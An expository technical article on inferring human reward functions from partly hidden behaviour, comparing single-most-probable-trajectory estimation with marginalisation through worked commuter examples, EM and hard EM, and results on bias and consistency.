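# Single most probable trajectories versus marginalisation in learning human values from behaviour

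## What is hidden when a learner infers values from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical account of what someone wants, from that person's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the standard definition, which assumes that the learner sees every step of the behaviour perfectly, though in practice the learner often does not.

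Suppose a woman leaves home at 8:30 and arrives at work at 9:00, and her phone logs only the start and end of the trip. One route runs through a park and another along a main road. The learner, a computer program, has to estimate whether she likes the park, but the log doesn't show which route she took, and that is the only choice relevant to the question.

### A model of a person choosing

IRL needs a model of how wants produce behaviour, and most work starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here, street corners), a set of actions (which way to walk next), and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function, and either a last time step or a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is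 the sequence of states the person visits and actions they take.

The reward is usually a weighted sum of features. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) write it as r(s; θ) = θᵀf(s), where f(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and θ is a list of weights. For a street corner, the features might be whether it lies in the park and how loud the traffic is. "She likes the park" means the park weight in θ is positive. Someone has to choose the features, and Arora and Doshi warn that accuracy depends heavily on the choice. If no feature represents dogs, the learner will wrongly infer that a woman who avoids the park because of the dogs dislikes parks.

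People do not always take the best option, so most models make the policy noisy. In the Boltzmann-rational model, better options are exponentially more likely:

π(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a now and carrying on in the same noisy way afterwards. The rationality coefficient β sets how sharply she favours better options. Suppose the park route is worth one unit more to her than the road. At β = 0 she picks at random, so she takes the park half the time. At β = 1 she takes it 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. Shah and colleagues leave β at 1 and compute Q backwards from the last time step:

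Q_t(s, a) = θᵀf(s) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′), with V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a)

V is a softened maximum. For two options worth 1 and 0 it comes to 1.31, a little above the better one. (Notation varies a lot here. Arora and Doshi divide Q by β where the formula above multiplies, and some authors use β for the discount factor.)

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this formula from maximum entropy. Among all the ways of choosing that reach a given satisfactory average reward, it requires the fewest assumptions about the person. Economists derived the formula differently, and Kang (2026) presents both derivations in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. In the economists' model, a person always takes the best option, but her payoff includes a random shock, such as a sudden wish for quiet, that the analyst cannot see and averages out. Under matching assumptions about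 the shocks, the two models give identical choice probabilities, so an analyst cannot distinguish them using only records of states and actions. On the economists' reading, the formula therefore already contains one sum over something hidden, the shock.

How much a learner infers from one choice depends on the β it assumes. Suppose she does prefer the park by one unit but takes the road one morning. Her true preferences give that choice a probability of 27% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5, so a learner that assumes the higher value will treat it as strong evidence that she doesn't prefer the park. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In their simulated grid worlds, overestimating β harmed learning more than underestimating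 it, and they advise erring low.

### From a walk to a belief about preferences

If the learner sees a whole trajectory τ, it can compute how probable that trajectory is under any θ:

p(τ | θ) = p(s₀) Π_t T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) π(a_t | s_t, θ)

This number is the likelihood when we treat it as a function of θ with the data fixed. Only the policy terms contain θ, so all the evidence about her preferences comes from her choices, not from where the pavement leads.

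The prior is the probability that the learner gives each θ before it sees any data, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior. Suppose there are only two candidates, one in which she values the park route one unit above the road and one in which she is indifferent. The learner gives each a prior of 50%, with β = 1, and sees her walk through the park. The walk has probability 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.50 under the second, so the posterior for the first rises to 59%. After five park mornings in a row, it would be 87%.

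The phone log records only part of the walk, so we cannot plug in the whole trajectory. The trajectory has an observed part y (home at 8:30, work at 9:00) and a hidden part z (the route). Statisticians call z a latent variable, which is a quantity that is in the model but not in the data. Nobody observes θ either, but θ stays the same from one morning to the next while every trip has its own z, so it is useful to reserve the word "latent" for z.

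### What can be missing

Roboticists call it occlusion when some steps are out of the observer's view. In *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a robot watches other robots from a fixed position and misses whole time steps when they pass out of sight. Arora and Doshi describe a robot that must cross hallways patrolled by two others. It sees only parts of their rounds and has to learn enough about their preferences to predict where they will be. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) study vehicles that lose and regain GPS signal as they move through a road network, which is the commuter's case with many vehicles. Sometimes only part of an action is missing. A robot working beside a fruit picker may see the hand move without knowing how hard it grips, though the grip differs between ripe and unripe fruit.

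A learner that drops the gaps and uses only the connected pieces wastes evidence. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) cites earlier work in which IRL improved once the learner inferred the occluded portion, because that portion may contain the informative choices. In the commuter example, dropping the gap would leave the learner with no evidence.

Noisy data record every step, but unreliably. A GPS fix may land halfway between the park path and the road. Here y is the sequence of readings and z is the true sequence of states and actions, which the readings narrow down but don't determine. Video is a harder case. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, give the example of footage of two co-pilots flying a plane. The frames jump forward in time and a pilot's nudge of the controls is easy to miss,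 so a program has to work out what the pilots did before it can infer anything about what they value.

In the extreme case, the learner sees only the final state of the environment. Shah and colleagues put a robot into a room where a person called Alice has been moving around for some time and a vase in the middle is still unbroken. Everything that happened before the robot arrived is hidden, and they sum over all the possible histories.

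The last kind of gap would remain even if a camera followed the person everywhere, because plans, goals for the day and beliefs are in her head. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes this person has full knowledge will conclude that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) treats beliefs and biases as unknowns alongside preferences. Once false beliefs are possible, a few actions often fit several sets of preferences, so its model computes a posterior over the competing explanations. Separating z from θ also takes some care here. If the commuter crosses the park on Tuesday because she is meeting a friend there, the errand belongs in z and is little evidence of her taste for parks. A model that doesn't include errands has to attribute Tuesday's walk to θ or to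 noise.

### Two ways to fill the gap, and two things to estimate

In single-trajectory estimation, the learner fills in the record with the most probable hidden trajectory and scores θ on the completed record. In marginalisation, it scores θ by the total probability of what it saw, summed over every hidden trajectory that fits. Both methods are circular, because the learner needs some idea of her tastes to tell which route is likely and some idea of the route to learn her tastes.

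Which way she walked and what she likes are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse. A single best guess can be a perfectly good answer to the first. If she dropped a glove this morning and the park route has a probability of 60%, the park is the best place to look first. But using that guess to estimate θ, as though someone had watched her take the park route, can mislead because it ignores the 40% chance that she went another way.

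A learner can also sum over routes and still report a single θ. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* does this. "Marginal" refers to the hidden steps, which the method sums out. "MAP" stands for maximum a posteriori, the most probable value given the data, and refers to θ. A reader who knows only that a method "picks the most probable answer" therefore can't tell how it treats the hidden steps.

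### Preferences that leave no trace

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it give the observations different probabilities. When two values give every possible observation the same probability, no amount of such data can separate them. With β = 1:

- Park worth 1, road worth 0: she takes the park with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73.
- Park worth 11, road worth 10: she takes the park with probability e¹¹ / (e¹¹ + e¹⁰) = 0.73.

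Her choices determine the difference in value between the two routes, but not how much she values either route on its own. They don't determine β either, since a difference of one unit at β = 1 gives the same 73% as half a unit at β = 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, a task in which the researcher already knows what the person is trying to achieve.

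A less obvious ambiguity remains even if the learner sees every step of infinitely many trips. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and we subtract 9 from her reward when she steps into the park, add 1 for each further step she takes inside it, and add 10 when she steps out. Discounted back to the start of the trip, these changes cancel exactly, so she behaves the same way under a quite different reward function. Kang gives the general result, which goes back to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, that when the transitions and the discount factor are known, choices determine a reward on states and actions only up to adjustments of this kind. Restricting the reward to states alone, as θᵀf(s) does, removes the ambiguity (apart from a constant) only if the transitions meet a further condition.

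Hiding part of the trajectory can make more of θ unidentifiable, and how much more depends on what is recorded. If both routes take exactly thirty minutes, she reaches work at 9:00 with probability 1 whatever she thinks of the park, so even ten years of arrival logs would leave the posterior equal to the prior. If the park route takes five minutes longer, her arrival time reveals her route and the logs become informative. Shah and colleagues' room example includes both cases. The intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about vases, because careless walking would often have broken it. Her feelings about the carpet hardly affect the final state, so it provides little information about them.

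### Why the learner needs θ itself

None of this matters for predicting tomorrow's log. If the routes are equally long, a learner that believes she loves the park and one that believes she is indifferent to it will both correctly predict that she arrives at 9:00 every day. The difference matters when someone uses θ to act on her behalf, for example by recommending either a more expensive flat beside the park or a cheaper one beside the road, and the log can't be used to check that advice.

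The main reason to infer a reward is to act in new situations. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that a learned policy may become useless after even a slight change in the environment, while the reward function still applies. Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". An accurate estimate matters more when a more powerful system acts on it. Steinhardt and Evans discuss IRL because others, especially Russell, have proposed it as a way for AI systems far more capable than people to learn human values.

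They also give an example of a system that predicts behaviour accurately but gets the person's values wrong. Someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring jobs predicts the behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A system that models the goal correctly could score 100%, but a few small errors elsewhere in its model would make it less accurate than the first. A learner that selects only for predictive accuracy would then keep the wrong values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* stresses that real people are much more complicated than the Boltzmann-rational model or any other commonly used model, so small errors are to be expected.

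## How does each method score a set of preferences?

Both methods start from the same quantity, p(y, z | θ), which is the probability of what the learner saw together with one way of filling in the rest. Marginalisation adds this up over all the completions, and single-trajectory estimation keeps only the largest:

- Marginal score: L(θ) = ln p(y | θ) = ln Σ_z p(y, z | θ)
- Single-trajectory score: S(θ) = ln max_z p(y, z | θ)

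The learner then reports the θ with the highest score. With many independent trips, each has its own hidden route, and the learner sums their scores. A learner with a prior adds ln p(θ) to the total under either method.

Maximising L is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation. Maximising S has a long history in work on hidden Markov models (HMMs), in which an unseen chain of states produces the observations. Its names there include Viterbi training, hard EM and segmental K-means. *Comparative Analysis of Viterbi Training and Maximum Likelihood Estimation for HMMs* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2013) sets out both objectives side by side and solves one model exactly.

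### A worked example: muddy shoes

Suppose the commuter has five routes to work, one through the park and four along different streets. The learner never sees her route, only whether her shoes are muddy when she arrives. She picks a route with probability proportional to its weight. Each street route has weight 1, and the park route has weight w = e^θ, where θ is how much more she values the park route than any one street route. The share of trips through the park is q = w / (w + 4), which is 20% if she is indifferent (θ = 0).

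The learner knows that her shoes end up muddy with probability 0.6 after the park and 0.2 after a street. Over 100 trips, she arrives with muddy shoes 30 times.

Marginalisation uses only the total probability of mud, which is 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.4q. The likelihood of 30 muddy trips in 100 is highest when this total equals 0.3, so q = 0.25. Solving w / (w + 4) = 1/4 gives w = 4/3 and θ = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29, which means she likes the park slightly more than a street.

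Single-trajectory estimation has to pick one route for each trip. Each street route has probability (1 − q)/4, so the candidates are:

| Shoes | Park route | Each street route | Park is the best guess when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy | 0.6q | 0.05(1 − q) | q > 1/13 |
| Clean | 0.4q | 0.2(1 − q) | q > 1/3 |

Once q passes 1/3, the park is the best guess for every trip, including the 70 clean ones. The score is then 30 ln(0.6q) + 70 ln(0.4q), which rises to −79.5 at q = 1. For q below 1/3, the score never gets above −189. The single-trajectory score is therefore highest when she always goes through the park, which requires θ → ∞. If she did, about 60 of the 100 trips would be expected to end muddy, but only 30 did.

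At q = 40%, the park is the most probable single route for a trip that left the shoes clean, even though the trip probably went along a street. The four streets have a combined probability of 75%, but each has under 19%, while the park has 25%.

### The bonus for an unambiguous path

The rule for conditional probability says that p(y, z | θ) = p(y | θ) · p(z | y, θ). The first factor doesn't contain z, so taking the maximum over z gives

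max_z p(y, z | θ) = p(y | θ) · max_z p(z | y, θ)

or, in logs, S(θ) = L(θ) + ln max_z p(z | y, θ).

If θ is fixed and the learner is inferring which way she walked, p(y | θ) is constant and the learner can ignore it. When the learner compares values of θ, both factors vary. The second factor, the posterior probability of the best completion, equals 1 if θ leaves no doubt about the hidden path and is smaller otherwise. Single-trajectory estimation therefore rewards preferences for making the hidden path unambiguous as well as for explaining the data.

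In the example, the bonus is much larger than the differences in fit:

| Park share q | Muddy trips expected | L (fit to the data) | Cost of ambiguity | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | −63.9 | −138.6 | −202.5 |
| 25% | 30 | −61.1 | −128.6 | −189.7 |
| 30% | 32 | −61.2 | −127.9 | −189.1 |
| 100% | 60 | −79.5 | 0 | −79.5 |

A share of 25% fits the mud better than 100% by 18.4 log units, which makes the observed record almost 100 million times more probable. But at 25%, the best guess at her route has a posterior probability of only 50% for a muddy trip and 21% for a clean one. Over 100 trips, this uncertainty lowers the single-trajectory score by 128.6 log units. At 100%, she could have taken only one route, so the score has no such deduction.

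More data of the same kind would not help, because the fit and the penalty for ambiguity both grow in proportion to the number of trips. With 300 muddy trips in 1,000, the marginal estimate would still be 25% and the single-trajectory estimate 100%. A prior keeps θ finite but doesn't correct the single-trajectory estimate either. With a standard normal prior on θ, the best single-trajectory estimate for the original 100 trips is θ ≈ 4.45, which still implies the park on 95.5% of trips. The same prior moves the marginal estimate from 25% to 23.5%.

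### Describing the streets as one route

Now suppose the learner's map has a single entry, "by street", in place of the four street routes. We give this entry weight 4 to keep the commuter's behaviour the same. The commuter, the shoes and the mud are as before.

Marginalisation still gives 25% and θ ≈ 0.29. It already adds the four street terms together, so combining them in the map first doesn't change the result.

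On the new map, the best single-trajectory answer changes from 100% park to 0%. On the old map, a commuter who never used the park could have taken any of four streets, and this ambiguity lowered the score by ln 4 per trip, or 138.6 in all. On the new map, a street trip has only one description, so the penalty disappears and the score at 0% rises from −202.5 to −63.9, above the −79.5 at 100%. The path is now certain at both extremes, so the choice between them depends on fit, and the 30 muddy trips observed are closer to the 20 expected at 0% than to the 60 expected at 100%. Shares in between still carry a penalty for ambiguity. The score falls as soon as q rises above 0%, and its one local peak between the extremes, at 30%, is only −92.0.

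So we conclude from the same shoes that she always goes through the park or that she never does, depending on how finely someone drew the map. Dividing a route into k equally likely versions leaves the sum unchanged but divides the largest term by k.

The map can still affect the result under marginalisation. If the modeller gave "by street" a weight of 1 instead of 4, as though it were one ordinary option, marginalisation would still give 25% park trips but would estimate θ = ln(1/3) ≈ −1.10, implying that she dislikes the park. Summing over hidden routes cannot correct the weights, because they are part of the model of how she chooses.

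### How one trip moves the estimate

Most IRL programs find the best θ by following the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Since ∇p = p ∇ ln p, the gradient of the marginal score is

∇L(θ) = Σ_z ∇p(y, z | θ) / p(y | θ) = Σ_z p(z | y, θ) ∇ ln p(y, z | θ)

Here ∇ ln p(y, z | θ) is the gradient the learner would use if it had watched the whole trajectory. Marginalisation averages these full-trajectory gradients, weighting each trajectory by its posterior probability. Single-trajectory estimation uses just one of them:

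∇S(θ) = ∇ ln p(y, z* | θ), where z* is the most probable completion at the current θ

(If two completions tie for the maximum, S can have a kink and no gradient at that point.)

In maximum-entropy IRL, as defined in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021), the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the probability of its transitions times e raised to its total reward. The commuter's five routes are a small case of this model. When the learner sees the full demonstrations, the gradient is the feature totals in the demonstrations minus the totals predicted under θ. When part of the trajectory is hidden, marginalisation replaces the demonstrated totals with their posterior average, while single-trajectory estimation uses the totals along z*.

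The commuter has one feature, which is 1 for a park trip and 0 for a street trip. Starting from indifference, with q = 20%, a muddy trip has a 43% posterior probability of having gone through the park. Marginalisation therefore gives it a gradient of 0.43 − 0.20 = 0.23. Single-trajectory estimation treats it as certainly a park trip and gives it 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. For a clean trip, the gradients are −0.09 for marginalisation and −0.20 for the single trajectory. Summed over the 100 trips, they are about 0.6 and 10. At q = 25%, the marginal gradient is zero, but the single-trajectory gradient is still 5, which pushes the single-trajectory estimate upwards.

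### Computing the sum and the maximum

Five routes are easy to list, but real walks usually have far too many. On a map with 20 street corners and four directions at each, a 30-step walk has 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences of moves. The forward-backward algorithm can compute the sum without listing them because the rest of her walk depends on where she is now, not on how she got there.

Let o_t(s) be the probability of what the learner recorded at time t if she was in state s, with o_t(s) = 1 if it recorded nothing. The forward pass starts from F_0(s) = p(s₀ = s) o_0(s) and continues

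F_{t+1}(s′) = o_{t+1}(s′) Σ_{s,a} F_t(s) π(a | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a)

F_t(s) is the total probability of all the walks that reach s at time t and produce the record up to then. Adding F over all states at the last step gives p(y | θ). The backward pass starts from B = 1 at the last step and works towards the beginning:

B_t(s) = Σ_{a,s′} π(a | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a) o_{t+1}(s′) B_{t+1}(s′)

B_t(s) is the probability of the rest of the record if she is in s at time t. The posterior probability that she was there is F_t(s) B_t(s) / p(y | θ), and a similar product gives the posterior probability of each action. These posteriors are enough to compute the averaged gradient. In the 20-corner town, where each move leads to only one corner, a forward pass takes about 20 × 4 × 30 = 2,400 operations.

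The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable trajectory by replacing the sum in the forward pass with a maximum:

M_{t+1}(s′) = o_{t+1}(s′) max_{s,a} M_t(s) π(a | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a)

M starts from the same values as F. At each step, the program also records which previous state and action gave the maximum. At the end, it picks the final state with the highest M and traces these records back to the start. This works because the most probable trajectory to a state must begin with the most probable trajectory to the state before it.

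The two forward passes take about the same number of steps, although Viterbi doesn't need the full backward pass. Both methods have to recompute the policy whenever θ changes. Even when every trajectory is fully observed, learning may require a forward-backward pass to compute the feature totals that θ predicts. Snoswell and colleagues found that earlier published algorithms for maximum-entropy IRL had only approximated these totals, and that computing them exactly improved the learned rewards.

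### EM and hard EM

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is another way to climb the marginal score. It turns a problem with hidden data into a series of problems with complete but weighted data:

1. Choose a starting θ.
2. In the E-step, use the current θ to compute the posterior over the hidden trajectories, for example with forward-backward.
3. In the M-step, choose the θ that maximises the average of ln p(y, z | θ) under that posterior, which stays fixed during this step.
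4. Repeat the two steps until θ stops changing appreciably.

For the commuter, the M-step sets q to the expected share of park trips. If q starts at 20%, the E-step gives each muddy trip a 43% chance of having gone through the park and each clean trip an 11% chance. That makes 20.6 expected park trips, so q becomes 20.6%. The next round raises it to 21.2%. EM takes about 27 rounds to get within a tenth of a percentage point of 25%. In most IRL problems the M-step is harder, because it is itself a full IRL problem with weighted trajectories.

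Neal and Hinton, in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, show that both steps maximise the same function. For any probability distribution Q over the hidden trajectories, it is

J(Q, θ) = Σ_z Q(z) ln p(y, z | θ) + H(Q)

where H(Q) = −Σ_z Q(z) ln Q(z) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how spread out it is. The E-step maximises J over Q, and the best Q is the posterior, at which point J equals L(θ). The M-step then maximises J over θ. Neither step can lower J, so the likelihood never falls from one round to the next.

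Hard EM replaces the E-step with the Viterbi algorithm. It finds the single most probable trajectory, refits θ as though the learner had watched that trajectory, and repeats. In terms of J, it allows only distributions Q that put all their weight on one trajectory and so have zero entropy, which means the algorithm climbs S. *Adjusted Viterbi training for hidden Markov models* (Lember and Koloydenko, 2006) studies this procedure because the Philips speech recognition system used it in place of EM. Lember and Koloydenko report that it generally stops after finitely many steps and is usually much faster than EM. But it need not raise the likelihood, and it can move away from the true parameters even when it starts at them.

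The commuter shows all of this on a small scale. Hard EM on the original map has three places to stop, depending on where q starts:

- Below 7.7%, it assigns every trip to a street, sets q to 0% and stays there.
- Between 7.7% and 33.3%, it assigns the 30 muddy trips to the park and the 70 clean ones to streets. It sets q to 30% and stays there.
- Above 33.3%, it assigns every trip to the park and heads for 100%.

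A learner that starts from indifference moves to 30% in one round. If it starts at the correct maximum-likelihood answer of 25%, it also moves to 30%, which raises S from −189.7 to −189.1 but slightly lowers the likelihood. If it starts at 40%, a reasonable estimate, it moves to 100%, and the likelihood falls by 17.6 log units.

The answer of 30% is fairly close to the marginal estimate, but hard EM finds it only because it gets stuck before reaching the maximum of its objective, so a better optimiser would make the estimate worse. The learner also can't rely on getting stuck near a good estimate. On the map with a single street route, the 30% region begins at q = 25%, so a learner that starts from indifference ends at 0%.

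Ordinary EM can get stuck too. Ueda and Nakano, in *Deterministic Annealing Variant of the EM Algorithm*, drew 100 numbers from a mixture of two bell curves centred at −2 and 2. From two unlucky starting points, EM converged to centres with the signs swapped, near 2.0 and −1.7. The commuter's marginal score has only one peak, so EM doesn't have this problem there.

### Between the sum and the maximum

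The two scores belong to one family:

S_κ(θ) = (1/κ) ln Σ_z p(y, z | θ)^κ

At κ = 1 this is the marginal score. As κ grows, the largest term dominates the sum. With N possible completions, S_κ lies between S and S + (ln N)/κ, so it approaches the single-trajectory score S as κ → ∞. Allahverdyan and Galstyan get the same family from statistical physics, where κ is an inverse temperature. They write κ as β, but it describes how the learner treats its uncertainty about the route and is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.

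The gradient of S_κ is again an average of full-trajectory gradients, with weights proportional to p(y, z | θ)^κ. For a muddy trip and an indifferent commuter, the park gets 43% of the weight at κ = 1, 69% at κ = 2 and 98% at κ = 5. The identity from earlier also carries over:

S_κ(θ) = L(θ) + (1/κ) ln Σ_z p(z | y, θ)^κ

The last term is zero at κ = 1, penalises ambiguity when κ is above 1, and rewards it when κ is below 1. A small increase in κ can change the answer greatly. On the original map, the best park share is 25% at κ = 1, about a third at κ = 1.1, and 100% at κ = 1.2.

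Ueda and Nakano use values of κ below 1 to help EM avoid bad local maxima. They start with a small κ, where the score has a single peak, and raise it gradually to 1. In their bell-curve test, this method reached the correct solution from both unlucky starting points. The final objective is still the ordinary likelihood, so the intermediate values of κ affect only the search.

Values of κ above 1 change the objective itself. *Unified Expectation Maximization* (Samdani, Chang and Roth, 2016) uses one parameter to cover standard EM, hard EM and a range of algorithms between them. *Unambiguity Regularization for Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Grammars* (Tu and Honavar, 2012) derives the κ family by adding a penalty of strength σ on the entropy of the hidden structure. The penalty multiplies the entropy term in J by 1 − σ, so κ = 1/(1 − σ). Setting σ to 0 gives EM, and any σ of 1 or more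 gives hard EM. For values in between, the algorithm raises the grammar's probabilities to the power κ before an ordinary E-step and leaves the M-step unchanged.

Tu and Honavar's hidden variable is the parse of a sentence, meaning its grammatical structure. They chose the penalty because natural language is much less ambiguous than it could be. For one newspaper sentence, a trained grammar allowed about 2 × 10³⁷ parses, but only a few had significant probability. They trained on English sentences of up to ten words and tested on sentences of all lengths. EM recovered 34.9% of the grammatical links between words, hard EM recovered 39.4%, and σ = 0.25 (κ = 4/3) did best of the five fixed settings with 40.3%. But the best setting varied a lot between languages. For Slovene, EM scored 30.6% and hard EM only 14.6%.

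A preference for unambiguous hidden structure helped in English, where there was independent evidence that the structure was unambiguous. The muddy shoes provide no such evidence about the commuter. If she takes the park on a quarter of her trips, a muddy arrival means there is a fifty-fifty chance that she came through the park, and a learner that favours certainty will get her preferences wrong.

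## When does each method get preferences wrong?

Suppose first that the learner's model of the person is correct, meaning that for some value θ* the formula p(y, z | θ*) gives the true probability of everything she does. An estimator is consistent if its estimate converges to θ* as the amount of data grows without limit. It is biased if its average over many data sets of the same size differs from θ*. Bias does little harm if it fades as data accumulate, but if it persists, the learner becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer.

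The marginal estimate is consistent when θ is identifiable (given some technical conditions). Over many independent trips, the average of ln p(y | θ) approaches its expected value. For any θ other than θ*, this expected value falls short of the value at θ* by

D(θ*, θ) = Σ_y p(y | θ*) ln [p(y | θ*) / p(y | θ)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree on every possible observation. When θ is identifiable, only θ* makes it zero, so the peak of the marginal score moves to θ*. The proof is harder for one long record, where each step depends on the one before. Leroux gave the proof for hidden Markov models in *Maximum-likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (1992).

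The single-trajectory estimate is generally inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge to the true θ as the data grow. The score's bonus for an unambiguous path usually peaks at a different θ and, as in the muddy shoes example, doesn't fade with more data.

### Filling in missing mornings

A simpler case shows which way the error tends to go. Suppose the commuter chooses between the park and the road each morning. Her phone recorded her choice on 60 out of 100 mornings, and she took the park on 36 of those. On the other 40 mornings the phone's battery was flat, for reasons unrelated to her route.

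Under marginalisation, a missing morning contributes a factor of q + (1 − q) = 1 to the likelihood whatever the park share q is, so it has no effect on the estimate. The estimated park share is 60%, or θ = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Single-trajectory estimation fills all 40 missing mornings with the more probable route, the park. That makes 76 park mornings in 100, and θ = ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15, almost three times as strong a preference. With a million mornings in the same proportions, this estimate would still be 76%.

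Little and Rubin concluded in *On Jointly Estimating Parameters and Missing Data by Maximizing the Complete-Data Likelihood* (1983) that maximising over the parameters and the missing values together lacks the good properties of maximum likelihood, except where the missing share shrinks to zero as the data grow. Here, the method exaggerates her preference because it assumes she took her favourite route whenever her route was not observed.

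### A new unknown with every observation

Neyman and Scott gave the classic example of this kind of failure in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations* (1948). In a version with commuters, many people each walk to work twice. Each person has her own usual time, and each walk differs from it by random noise with variance σ², which is the same for everyone. The learner wants to estimate σ² but can't observe the usual times.

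Joint maximisation sets each person's usual time to the average of her two walks, which makes the squared deviations as small as possible. If she took 28 and 32 minutes, her usual time is set to 30, and the average squared deviation is 4. If her usual time were really 27 or 33, the average squared deviation from it would be 13. In general, the average squared deviation under joint maximisation is a quarter of the squared difference between the two times. That squared difference averages 2σ², so as more people take part, the variance estimate tends to σ²/2, half the true value.

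Adding more people doesn't correct the error, because each person adds an unknown usual time and only two readings from which to estimate it. A learner does converge to the right σ² if it models the usual times as normally distributed with unknown mean and variance, and marginalises over them. Inferring preferences from partly hidden trips poses the same problem, since each trip adds its own hidden route. Underestimating the noise in someone's choices means overestimating her rationality, which was the more harmful mistake in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations.

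### Sorting people into groups

Now suppose that half the people in a town value the park at +μ and half at −μ. The learner gets one noisy reading of each person's taste, with a standard deviation of 1, and doesn't know who belongs to which group. Hard EM assigns everyone with a positive reading to the first group and everyone else to the second. Its estimate of μ is therefore the average distance of the readings from zero, which with unlimited data comes to

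√(2/π) e^(−μ²/2) + μ(1 − 2Φ(−μ))

Here Φ(−μ) is the probability that noise puts a person's reading on the wrong side of zero.

| True μ | People on the wrong side | Hard EM's estimate of μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.02 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.00 |

If μ is 0, everyone in town is indifferent, yet the learner infers two camps 1.6 units apart. The estimate is right to two decimal places when μ is 3, because almost nobody falls on the wrong side.

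Ordinary EM gives each person partial membership of both groups. If its current estimate is μ = 1, a reading of 0.2 has a 60% chance of coming from the first group and a 40% chance of coming from the second. The reading therefore contributes 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.04 to the new average, whereas hard EM counts the full 0.2. The marginal estimate converges to the truth in every row of the table, but it converges slowly when μ is 0, because a small μ changes the distribution of readings only by an amount roughly proportional to μ². Even with 10,000 people, the estimate might be about 0.1.

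The same thing happens in hidden Markov models, as Lember and Koloydenko explain in *The adjusted Viterbi training for hidden Markov models* (2008). Hard EM groups the observations by their most probable hidden state. Even if it uses the true parameters to do this, each group generally has a different distribution from the one that the state produces. They prove that, under mild conditions, each group's distribution converges to a limit as the data grow. The difference between this limit and the state's true distribution depends only on the parameters, so an algorithm can calculate it and correct for it.

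Adjusted Viterbi training corrects the bias in hard EM. Let h(θ) be the estimate that one round of hard EM would give with unlimited data if θ were true and were used for the sorting. Each round of the adjusted method takes a hard EM step from the current θ, then adds θ − h(θ). In the two-group example with a true μ of 1, ordinary hard EM gives 1.17 in every round. With the correction, the successive estimates are 1.17, 1.05, 1.01 and 1.00.

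The correction doesn't depend on the data, so it adds little computation to each round. In simulations that Lember and Koloydenko cite, the adjusted estimates were always comparable to EM's. But h can be very hard to compute for a general hidden Markov model, and the program may have to estimate it by simulation. The method also restores only one property, that the algorithm stays at the true parameters if it starts there with enough data. It might not reach them from a bad starting point.

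### When the two methods agree

If N hidden trajectories fit an observation, the most probable of them has a posterior probability of at least 1/N. This limits the gap between the two scores:

L(θ) − ln N ≤ S(θ) ≤ L(θ)

So if one θ has a marginal score more than ln N higher than another's, its single-trajectory score must also be higher. For n separate trips, the threshold is n ln N.

This guarantee is weak for preferences. If the commuter values the park one unit above the road and the learner watches every trip in full, her true preferences have an average advantage of 0.11 log units per trip over indifference. That is much less than the possible gap for two routes, ln 2 = 0.69, so the bound excludes only values of θ that fit very badly.

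The two methods agree much more closely when one path is far more probable than the rest. If the best path has a posterior probability of at least 99% under every θ worth considering, the scores differ by at most about 0.01 log units per trip, or 1 log unit over 100 trips. Accurate GPS readings every few seconds could make one path this probable.

Ambiguity is also harmless if it is the same for every θ. Suppose the commuter crosses the road at either the start or the end of each trip, with equal probability whatever her tastes. Every route then has two versions, which lowers the single-trajectory score by ln 2 per trip at every θ, so the same θ still scores highest.

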